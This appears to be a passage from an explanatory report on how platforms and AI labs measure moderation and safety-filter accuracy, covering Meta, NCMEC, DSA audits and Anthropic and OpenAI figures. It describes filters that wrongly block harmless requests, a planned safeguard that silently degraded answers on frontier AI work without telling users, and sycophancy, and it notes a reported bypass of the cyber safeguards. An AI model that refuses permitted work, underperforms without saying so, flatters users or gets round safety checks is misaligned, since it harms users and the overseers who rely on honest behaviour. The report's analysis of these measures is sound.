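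Appeals could further distort the count of mistakes. If speakers of one language rarely appeal, perhaps because the form is badly translated, Meta will restore few of their posts and will seem to have removed few by mistake.

Little public data shows how many automatic catches are mistakes. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the company to publish the number of restrictions on profiles, pages and accounts by region and country. Meta says it has partly implemented this and points to its Digital Services Act (DSA) reports, which cover only the EU. Even a full count of restrictions wouldn't show how many were wrong. The DSA reports give accuracy figures for official EU languages, which leaves out Arabic, Hindi and most of the other languages Meta's users speak.

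### What police can use

Outsiders can sometimes see what happens to a company's flags when the company passes them to the police. When US companies become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services, they must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the reports to police around the world. Many of these reports start with an automatic match or a classifier.

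Germany's federal police office, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Slightly more than half, 106,353, concerned something criminal under German law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). The share was about the same in 2023, when 89,336 reports were criminally relevant, according to a parliamentary paper (Bundestag, 2025), out of the 180,287 that Germany told the European Commission it had received.

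Few reports led to further police work. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the head of the BKA said the agency had forwarded cases to the state authorities 16,000 times. That is about 8% of the number of reports.

Neither 52% nor 8% is the precision of the companies' systems. An image can be illegal in the United States and legal in Germany. Police can also combine several reports about one user into a single case, as Sweden told the Commission its police do, and a correct report can contain too little information to identify anyone. If the BKA judged the reports correctly, the 52% works better as a lower limit on precision. That figure still matters to the police, who also have to look through the other 99,000 reports.

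More reports don't necessarily lead to more investigations. Denmark received 44% more reports in 2024 than in 2022 (10,918, up from 7,556), but its police opened fewer cases (2,097, down from 2,474). The police may have had limited staff, or the additional reports may have been less useful, but we can't tell which from the Commission's figures.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* classes more than 18.8 million reports as referrals, which contain enough information for the police to act on, and more than 4.5 million as informational. An informational report either lacks that information or concerns a widely shared image that companies have reported many times. The two numbers add up to more than the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received, so they aren't shares of that total. In more than 10% of the reports from companies, NCMEC couldn't work out where the offence had taken place.

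The largest group of unusable reports came from Amazon's AI division, which submitted more than 1.1 million reports about possible abuse material in AI training data. None contained information about an offender or victim that police could act on. Amazon may have been right about every file, but high precision doesn't help the police if the company can't tell them where an image came from or who shared it.

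In March 2026, NCMEC complained in a letter to Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions of those reports lack basic information (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, 2026). Meta submitted nearly 11 million of the 2025 reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants*, and NCMEC had concerns about the quality of many of them.

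Grassley demanded answers from eight companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), NCMEC later told him that all eight had significantly improved their reporting. Snap (2026), one of the eight, objected that NCMEC had ignored progress Snap had already made. After discussing its reports with NCMEC in May 2024, Snap more than halved the number it filed as "online enticement", partly by moving some to other categories, and said the remaining ones were more robust.

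## What have auditors and outside researchers checked?

Nearly all the figures that platforms publish about their moderation come from their own logs and reviewers. An outsider can check such a figure in three ways. They can recalculate it to see whether the company calculated it as described, assess how well that method measures what readers want to know, or relabel the underlying content to see whether the company correctly separated violations from harmless posts.

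A figure can pass one of these checks and fail the others. An auditor with access to a company's logs can confirm a proactive rate of 97%, but the rate still wouldn't measure recall or show how many removals were mistakes. The two best-known reviews of Meta's figures covered the choice of measure and the calculation, but not the labels.

### The 2019 advisory group

In 2018, Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess its enforcement report. The group's seven members were academics from fields such as law, criminology and politics. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they wrote anything, so the money didn't depend on their conclusions.

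Facebook asked the group whether its metrics were accurate and meaningful. According to *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (Plumb, 2019), Facebook gave members confidential information about how it wrote its rules, detected violations, and sampled and labelled content. They could question the engineers and data scientists who produced the metrics, and saw more detailed breakdowns than the public did. But they had no access to user data, didn't audit the data behind the metrics, and weren't asked to check Facebook's labelling.

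The group could therefore judge the choice of measures, but not whether the numbers or the labels were right. Facebook's report had three metrics at the time: prevalence, content actioned and the proactive rate. Plumb writes in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group found them reasonable and in line with best practice, and noted that prevalence resembled the way authorities measure crime. The group also found Facebook's checks on its own reviewers well designed, "if executed as described".

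The comparison with crime supports prevalence much better than it supports the proactive rate. Plumb noted that the authorities also look at how many crimes may have happened without the police knowing, and the group wanted Facebook to add such measures. The share of a police force's arrests that began without a call from the public doesn't show whether the force catches most burglars.

The first of the group's 15 recommendations was to publish accuracy rates, which Meta began to do, in part, six years later. The ninth would have gone further by having Facebook report the content it acted on, and the content it found proactively, as shares of all the violating content it estimated to be on the platform. The share found proactively is close to the classifier's recall.

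Facebook replied that it would first need to estimate the number of violating posts, whereas its prevalence sample consisted of views. It had discussed a possible conversion with the group, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which gives each sampled post less weight the more views it had:

estimated violating posts = (total views ÷ sampled views) × the sum of (1 ÷ the post's views) over the sampled violating views

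Suppose a platform has a billion views and samples 100,000 of them. Each sampled view of a violating post adds a hundredth of a post to the estimate if the post has a million views, but 1,000 posts if it has 10 views. The estimate would vary greatly depending on how many obscure posts were in the sample. The sample could never include posts that Facebook removed before anyone saw them.

The group accepted this objection, which is sound but only rules out reusing the existing sample. Facebook could have drawn a new sample of posts. Plumb acknowledged that this would take a separate labelling effort and called it "not a priority". Around the same time, the senior engineer whose note later leaked estimated that Facebook removed about 2% of hate speech.

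Two other recommendations could have helped outsiders judge the labels. The group wanted Facebook to compare its reviewers' judgments with users' own reading of the rules. Facebook declined because its research suggested that users often didn't know the rules. That's a reasonable answer if the aim is to check whether reviewers apply the rules as written, but less so if it's to find out whether the rules match what people consider abusive. The group also asked for anonymised or aggregated versions of the data behind the metrics, and Facebook said it was exploring ways to provide them.

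### EY's examination of one quarter

In November 2021, a month after newspapers published the leaked estimates, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) announced that the accounting firm EY would audit the metrics for the last quarter of that year. EY examined two assertions by Meta's management, that the company had effective internal controls over how it prepared the report and that it had calculated the quarter's figures according to its stated criteria. In May 2022, EY concluded that both assertions were "fairly stated, in all material respects", which accountants call a clean opinion.

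According to Meta's list of the controls assessed, the company calculates each metric at least twice, once in its measurement systems and once with independent scripts, and investigates any difference above 0.1% before publication. It checks that data match across the systems that act on content, measure the results and publish them. It also looks for the cause of any large change in a metric and restricts who can access or alter these systems.

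These checks are worth having because they should catch a script that counts removals twice or an employee who secretly edits a number. But EY stated that it gave no assurance about Meta's "identifying, labeling, or actioning of violating content". It also expressed no opinion on Meta's appendix explaining its methods, and warned that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results.

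Recalculating the proactive rate can't reveal missed violations, because the formula doesn't include them. Prevalence counts them, but it depends on labels that EY didn't check. If Meta's reviewers had wrongly labeled half of the hate speech in the sample as harmless, both of Meta's calculations would still have agreed to within 0.1%.

The figures EY examined include many reversed decisions. Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces of spam during the quarter, about 4.5% of the 1.2 billion it acted on, although users had appealed only 21,600 removals. Meta must therefore have made most of these reversals without an appeal, and some may have been of removals from earlier quarters. The proactive rate for spam, which doesn't subtract restored content, was 99.6%.

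### What Meta has had to correct

Meta keeps a public log of its calculation errors. In July 2019, two months after the advisory group published its report, Facebook found that its systems had miscounted actions taken within a few milliseconds of each other. The error affected the published counts and proactive rates for three quarters, starting with the third quarter of 2018. The group couldn't have noticed the error because it hadn't audited the data. Facebook said the error changed only the count of its actions, not the actions themselves.

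Some later corrections were large. Facebook corrected its count of actions against violent and graphic content on Instagram for early 2020 from 2.3 million to 2.8 million. In February 2021, it raised its figure for the prevalence of such content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 from 0.05–0.06% of views to about 0.07%.

Other entries record content that moved from one policy area to another. In 2020, Facebook stopped counting "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech, which changed the hate speech figures it had published for three quarters, including the proactive rate. Moving content this way can change the rate even if detection stays the same. Suppose a company removed 1,000 posts for hate speech and found 900 of them first, a rate of 90%. If it then moves 200 of those posts to another category, and it had found 140 of the 200 first, the rate for the remaining 800 is 95%.

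Meta has made two main changes to how it calculates the proactive rate. In late 2022, it tightened its definition of a proactive find and published the rates under both the old and new methods for two quarters, so readers could see the effect. In 2023, it changed how it counts reported comments, but the log entry for that change doesn't give the old and new figures side by side. Readers who compare rates from before and after the 2023 change can't separate the effect of better detection from that of the new method.

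### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires a yearly outside audit of every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 of these audits. The auditors gave a separate opinion on each legal obligation. Of these opinions, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative.

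The overall verdicts are less useful. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative one. X received one despite having no negative opinion on any single obligation, because the European Commission had so many investigations open against it. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

On the basic duty to publish moderation figures in transparency reports, 22% of the auditors' opinions were negative and 30% were positive with comments. Auditors found that some reports lacked accuracy and error rates for automated tools, and that some published numbers didn't match the company's internal data. On the extra duties for the largest services, three opinions were negative and seven were positive with comments. One complaint was that some companies hadn't broken down their accuracy figures by language.

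Outside researchers couldn't have found the mismatches that the auditors did, because finding them required access to the company's data. It is harder to tell how deeply the auditors looked. An auditor can test a company's procedures or test the data itself, for instance by recalculating a number from the logs, and KPMG found that the audit reports didn't consistently disclose which the auditors had done.

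A favorable audit also doesn't guarantee sound figures in the next report. Snapchat was one of only two services without a negative opinion in 2025, yet its next transparency report contained the inconsistent accuracy, precision and recall figures. The auditor couldn't have checked figures that didn't exist yet, but anyone could have found the inconsistency before publication with a few lines of arithmetic.

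### Comparing two sets of filings

Researchers can check some of the calculations without inside access, because the DSA requires companies both to publish summary reports on their moderation and to send a record of each decision, with the reason for it, to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630 million records that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the summary reports.

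The table shows how many actions each company took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The two columns should be about the same.

| Platform | Individual records | Summary report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
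| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

For Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's ads business, the number of actions in the companies' summaries is reasonably close to the number in their records. But LinkedIn and Snapchat reported nearly 30 times as many actions in their summaries, and YouTube reported about 180 times as many for user content.

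For actions that followed a legal notice from a user or an organisation, some platforms' records show more actions than their summaries. Snapchat's records contain about 1.76 million of these actions, while its summary gives 2,961. Snapchat may have miscategorised some actions in one of the two filings, but that can't be the whole explanation, because its records across all categories total only 2.45 million.

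Gaps this large could change any rate calculated from the filings. Own-initiative actions make up 28% of Snapchat's records but more than 99.9% of the actions in its summary. This share isn't the same as the proactive rate, because a company may count a removal that follows an ordinary user report as its own initiative. Still, a researcher who used it as a rough substitute would reach opposite conclusions about Snapchat depending on the filing.

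The filings are also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked no records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, although it had processed practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues considered that combination implausible. They suspect that separate teams or systems produce the two filings. That seems more likely than an attempt to mislead, since a company trying to deceive regulators would probably make its numbers match.

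Many accuracy figures by language were missing. The Commission asks platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave none by language or country. The paper lists LinkedIn as covering 22 languages in one place and as reporting by country in another.

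Country figures are a poor substitute for figures by language. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so a classifier that worked well in Dutch and badly in German could still look adequate. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it may not know how well its classifiers work in each language either.

This kind of comparison can show that at least one filing is wrong or that the two count different things, but not that matching numbers are correct or measure anything useful. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's summary report 4.67 out of 5 for reporting quality, the same score as Meta's two platforms. Yet the recall in that report probably leaves out the violations X never noticed.

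### ChatGPT's new obligations

The same rules will soon apply to an AI lab, OpenAI. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold for designation.

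According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), OpenAI will have to assess its service's risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include illegal content and harm to children and to users' mental health. The company must take steps to reduce them, undergo yearly independent audits, publish a transparency report every six months and keep a public archive of its ads. It must also give approved researchers access to data, with safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets. If it doesn't comply, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

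It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the audits will cover. The 159 million figure counts people who use its search function, but many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They argue that the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the designation is read to cover only search, an auditor might examine how ChatGPT handles search results about explosives but not how it responds when someone asks for instructions without triggering a search.

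An auditor with broad access could recalculate OpenAI's published accuracy figures from its logs and check that they cover every official EU language. It could also find out how OpenAI chose the conversations used to calculate them, information that is missing for YouTube's recall figure. To test for missed violations, the auditor would need to draw a random sample that included conversations the safety filter let through, and have its own reviewers label them without knowing the filter's decisions. It would need strict privacy protections because the conversations are private.

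The public may wait a while for the results. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, and according to KPMG, Temu still hadn't published an audit report in December 2025. If OpenAI took as long, its first report wouldn't appear until 2028.

Outside researchers may be able to examine ChatGPT sooner. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to study whether Google's AI-generated summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could make similar requests about ChatGPT if their work concerns the risks the law covers.

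### Testing from outside

Outsiders can also test a platform without access to its data, by posting something that breaks the rules and checking whether the platform blocks it. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters ran ads on Facebook and Instagram that offered a return of 10% a week. Meta bans promotions of get-rich-quick schemes. According to his account, reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes, the ads began to go live within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users. Meta's software suggested improving them with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

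This method avoids disputes about labels because the tester knows the right answer in advance. But Horwitz ran only a few ads, all of one type, and he deliberately used a weak point in the system by buying them through agencies with protected accounts. A person must review a flagged ad from such an account before Meta takes it down. In an earlier test without a protected account, Meta's systems shut down his ads right away. His result is good evidence that the protected accounts were a loophole, but it can't be used to estimate recall for scam ads in general.

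A larger test could give a rough estimate of the share of such ads that Meta catches by that route. If somebody placed 10 independently and all of them ran, the true share could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 ads, the limit would be about 3%. Testers would have to make sure that nobody lost money, as Horwitz did by telling everyone who replied that he was a reporter.

The other option is to look for violations already on the platform. Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, seems ideal for this because anyone can search it by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to see how well Meta was dealing with a large number of scam ads, many with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity.

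According to internal documents seen by Reuters, Meta staff then identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most when looking for scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms. The aim, according to the documents, was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none on the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the verification rule. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

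Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that this was not misleading, because the ads disappeared from Meta's platforms as well as the library. He added that teams regularly check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deletions were real and protected some users. But the number of scam ads in the library is a good guide to the number on the platform only if Meta treats the ads that regulators search for like all the others. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads in a country and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the same searches will find none, although 95% of the scam ads are still running. The documents also refer to managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, which is hard to reconcile with an effort aimed only at reducing their number.

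Regulators could have tested for this by also searching for names and phrases that hardly anyone in Japan looked up, and comparing the results with those from their usual searches.

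## What do AI labs report about their safety filters?

AI labs publish three kinds of figures about their safety filters. Counts, such as the number of banned accounts, show how much a lab did. Test scores show how well a classifier handled examples the lab collected and labelled. Rates on real traffic, such as the share of conversations a filter interrupts, show what happens when people use the product. To find out what a filter misses in practice, a lab would have to label a sample of the conversations the filter let through. Few of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish come from such a sample.

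### Banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, updates its enforcement counts every six months. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and the July update reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
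|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturn rate | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 bans | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but this doesn't show that misuse surged or that Anthropic became much better at catching it. Anthropic publishes a single total for accounts banned for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves. Stricter location checks alone could have added millions of bans while the amount of misuse and the quality of the classifiers stayed the same. Bans would also rise if Anthropic gained customers or if a few spammers opened accounts by the thousand. The page doesn't give the number of active accounts, so readers can't work out whether the share of accounts that Anthropic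 bans went up.

The overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. It tripled, which may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or may reflect appeals from people banned over their location. Someone whom Anthropic has wrongly placed in an unsupported country can probably prove it fairly easily. Suppose that 50,000 of the appeals in 2026 came from people banned for misuse and 3% of those succeeded, much as before, while the other 348,000 came from people banned over their location and 11.6% of those succeeded. About 42,000 appeals would then have succeeded in total, and the overturn rate would have tripled even though Anthropic was as accurate about misuse as before. The company could settle the question by publishing bans, appeals and overturns separately for each ban reason.

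Appeals are a biased measure of mistaken bans, so they give only a wide range for the total. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Both labs also publish how many reports of suspected abuse material they send to NCMEC. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports, and Anthropic lists 15,079.

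OpenAI filed more than eight times as many reports, but the difference is weak evidence of which company has the bigger problem or the better filter. The number of reports depends on how many people use each service and what they can do with it. Claude produces only text, for example, while OpenAI has also offered a video generator. A company that found 90% of a small amount of abuse material could file far fewer reports than one that found 10% of a large amount.

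Anthropic's breakdown is more informative than its total. Hash matches with known images led to 12,614 of its reports, a classifier for new material led to 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar offences. These add up to 14,825, 254 short of the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference on the page. Hash matches are very rarely wrong, so if the reports contain many mistakes, most are probably among the classifier's 2,018. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for either group.

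The trend in Anthropic's reporting is unclear because the company changed its unit. It counted 5,005 pieces of content for the second half of 2025, then 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026. OpenAI publishes both counts, and they are nearly equal, with 126,226 pieces of content in 126,597 reports. If Anthropic's two counts were also nearly equal, its reporting would have tripled, but one report can cover many images, so we can't be sure.

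### Filings under the Digital Services Act

OpenAI and Anthropic both file reports under the DSA, and OpenAI did so before the Commission designated ChatGPT as a service with stricter duties. Their filings consist of data files and a separate explanatory document, which is worth reading first because some of the categories don't mean what a reader would expect.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that its "own-initiative" moderation category covers "both proactive and reactive enforcement". The category includes any action that didn't follow a government order or a formal notice, so dividing own-initiative actions by all actions wouldn't give a proactive rate. In its filing for 2024, OpenAI describes actions that began with user reports under the same heading, which suggests that these are the reactive part.

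Suppose OpenAI reported 1,000 own-initiative actions and 50 actions after formal notices. The proactive rate would appear to be 95%. If 600 of the 1,000 had begun with ordinary user reports, the real rate would be 38%. The filing would look the same in both cases, so nobody can derive a proactive rate from it.

The number of actions is also larger than the number of violations, because OpenAI counts two actions when it hides a piece of content and closes the account that posted it. OpenAI also reports warnings under "suspension of the service", so that category includes users who were warned but kept full access. Its total could greatly overstate how many people lost access.

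In its 2024 filing, OpenAI reported a test result instead of an error rate as its measure of accuracy. The company said a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots a classifier's precision against its recall at every possible threshold, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier.

A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71, or from 0.65 to 0.92, and the filing doesn't give the starting score. The area also doesn't show how the model performs at the one threshold OpenAI uses. Because precision depends on how common violations are, the area does too, and it could be much lower on ordinary traffic than on the test set. The result is decent evidence that the new model was better than the old one, especially as the improvement held in 98% of the languages tested, but it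 doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

OpenAI seems to have had better data than it published. According to the same filing, people periodically checked the outputs of its automated systems. The company also ran a classifier for abuse material on every image and video that users uploaded to its consumer services, and a human moderator reviewed what the classifier flagged. OpenAI could therefore have calculated the classifier's precision, the share of flags that moderators confirmed, but the filing's section on accuracy doesn't include that number.

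Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that the law applies to. Anthropic says the EU's reporting template is "not always suitable" for such a service. That's a fair complaint, since the EU designed the template around content that people post for others to see. But the mismatch means readers can't use the filing's figures to judge how well Anthropic filters conversations with Claude in general.

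### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Labs publish their most detailed figures in system cards (reports on a model's testing, published when the model is released) and in the accompanying announcements. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a useful case because its filters are unusually strict and the company has written a lot about them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says it is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use. Fable 5 adds classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. If a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal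 with a reason, unless they have set up the same fallback.

Anthropic has published several figures about these filters and those on Fable 5.1, the version it released in September:

| Measure | Result | What Anthropic measured |
|---|---|---|
| How often the filters fire | Under 5% of sessions on average | Use of Fable 5, June |
| Blocking of one reported bypass | Over 99% of cases | Fable 5 with a new classifier, June |
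| Change in biology fallbacks | Down about 85% | Fable 5 across Anthropic's products, August |
| Recall for harmful cyber requests | At the top of the scale | Labelled examples, Fable 5.1, September |
| Defensive coding blocked | Less than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 | Sessions from two older models, Fable 5.1, September |

Interpreting these results requires knowing what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as breaking into a system to test its defences. They should allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, "low-risk dual use", falls between these and includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them on purpose. It calls this a "safety margin"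 and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic wants the classifier to block a request from a security consultant who is testing a client's network with permission, even though the consultant is doing nothing wrong. That block is a false positive if precision means the share of blocked requests that came from people with bad intentions, but it's correct if precision means the share that should be blocked under the policy. The same filter could have a precision of 90% by the second definition and 1% by the first, so a lab that publishes the figure has to say which definition it uses.

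### How often the filters fire

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure comes from real use, but it includes false alarms as well as correct detections.

Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly flags 4% of the rest. The filter would fire in 4.01% of sessions if it caught every harmful one, and in 4.00% if it caught none. Because these rates are almost the same, readers can't work out the recall or precision of Fable 5's filters from the share of sessions in which they fire.

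The 5% does limit the share of sessions that users lose on average, but people who work in the blocked subjects lose a far larger share. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from about 93% to 56%. If the whole drop came from blocked questions, and the model would have done as well on those as on the others, the filters blocked about 40% of the test. These are exam questions, so hardly any of them can have come from somebody planning an attack. The Batch also pointed out that any score measured with the classifiers on could change, because Anthropic can retune them at any time.

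Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a journalist asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch. The filter wrongly sent the question to the weaker model, though the same question soon worked normally. One example can't establish an error rate, but it shows how users help a lab find false positives by noticing the block and complaining.

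Users couldn't have done this with one of the original safeguards. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at helping with frontier AI development without telling the user. A user who got a worse answer couldn't have known whether the safeguard had caused it or the problem was just hard. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, was among those who drew attention to this. mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, objected that a figure of "0.03% of traffic" wasn't reassuring, because it measured only how often the safeguard fired. This objection is right, and it also applies to the 5%. Anthropic responded to the criticism within days by making the safeguard a visible fallback like the others.

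### Two updates, each with half the figures

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software flaws.

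Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, which is good evidence that it fixed the problem it knew about. But that figure measures recall only for one technique, which Anthropic built the classifier to recognise. The classifier could still miss most attempts of a kind that nobody has reported. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to the same post, which gives no figure for the increase.

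Anthropic's August update, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), has the opposite gap because it gives no recall figure for either the original classifier or the retrained one. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, including many about symptoms and lab results. The update reports that the retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic also checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research requests.

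Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful, and the new one flags 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all 10 harmful requests or only five. If they include only five, the new classifier misses five harmful requests that the old one flagged. Telling these cases apart requires running both versions on a labelled set of harmful requests. Anthropic presumably has the results of such a test, since it says it checked.

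If the update released only requests that Anthropic is willing to answer, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false positives by its current rules, so the old classifier's precision was at most about 15%. Anthropic chose this deliberately, arguing that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months and that allowing a dangerous request could be catastrophic. Low precision was a defensible choice because wrongly blocking a request does much less harm than allowing a dangerous one, particularly as most blocked users still got an answer from another model.

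### Recall on a test set

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 comes closest to reporting recall. It describes a two-stage filter. In the first stage, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the flagged conversation. Harmful conversations that the probe misses never reach the second stage. If the probe flagged 95% of harmful conversations and the second stage blocked 98% of those, the filter's recall would be about 93%.

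Anthropic tested the filter on examples of every kind of cyber request it should block, and defined recall as the share it flagged. The filter's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they reached the top of the scale. This result rules out obvious gaps, such as recognising ransomware but not spyware. It can't show how the filter would do on requests unlike those in the test. A high score is also easier to get if the test examples resemble the ones used in training.

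The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on the company's standard set of forbidden requests, and that the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental changes. OpenAI replaced it with a harder set of longer conversations, designed to resemble real use. Scores were lower because the new set was harder, so a reader who compared the two could have concluded that the models had become less safe.

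For its other cyber tests, Anthropic used real conversations. To test whether the filter blocks people looking for security flaws, it drew conversations from its monitoring probes and had a language model label them. These examples are more realistic than invented ones, but if only conversations flagged by a probe can enter the sample, it leaves out any that the probes missed. Recall measured this way has the same weakness as the figure TikTok seems to have reported.

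To measure false positives, Anthropic took a general mix of cyber-related sessions from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The design is sensible because the sessions come from people doing ordinary work with models that had looser filters. But the result is a false positive rate among defensive cyber sessions, which must be far higher than the rate among all harmless sessions. The model that labels the sessions may also make the same mistakes as the classifier.

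**Scores for the model alone.** The same system card gives much more exact figures for how the model itself responds. These aren't filter results, because Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. With claude.ai's standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Without them, the figures were 94.67% and 0%.

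The card reports that the model almost never refuses a harmless request, but also that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. Both are true, because a classifier can block a request that the model would have answered. The 0.34% figure comes from a test in which the classifiers were switched off, so it is not the false positive rate of Fable 5.1's safeguards.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, again with cyber and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results for 5.1 may not apply to 5.2, since Anthropic may have changed the model, the classifiers or both.

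### An older measurement on real responses

The GPT-5 system card also contains a better kind of measurement, though for a different problem: sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5, a drop of 64%. OpenAI then gave some users GPT-5 and compared random samples of real responses. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

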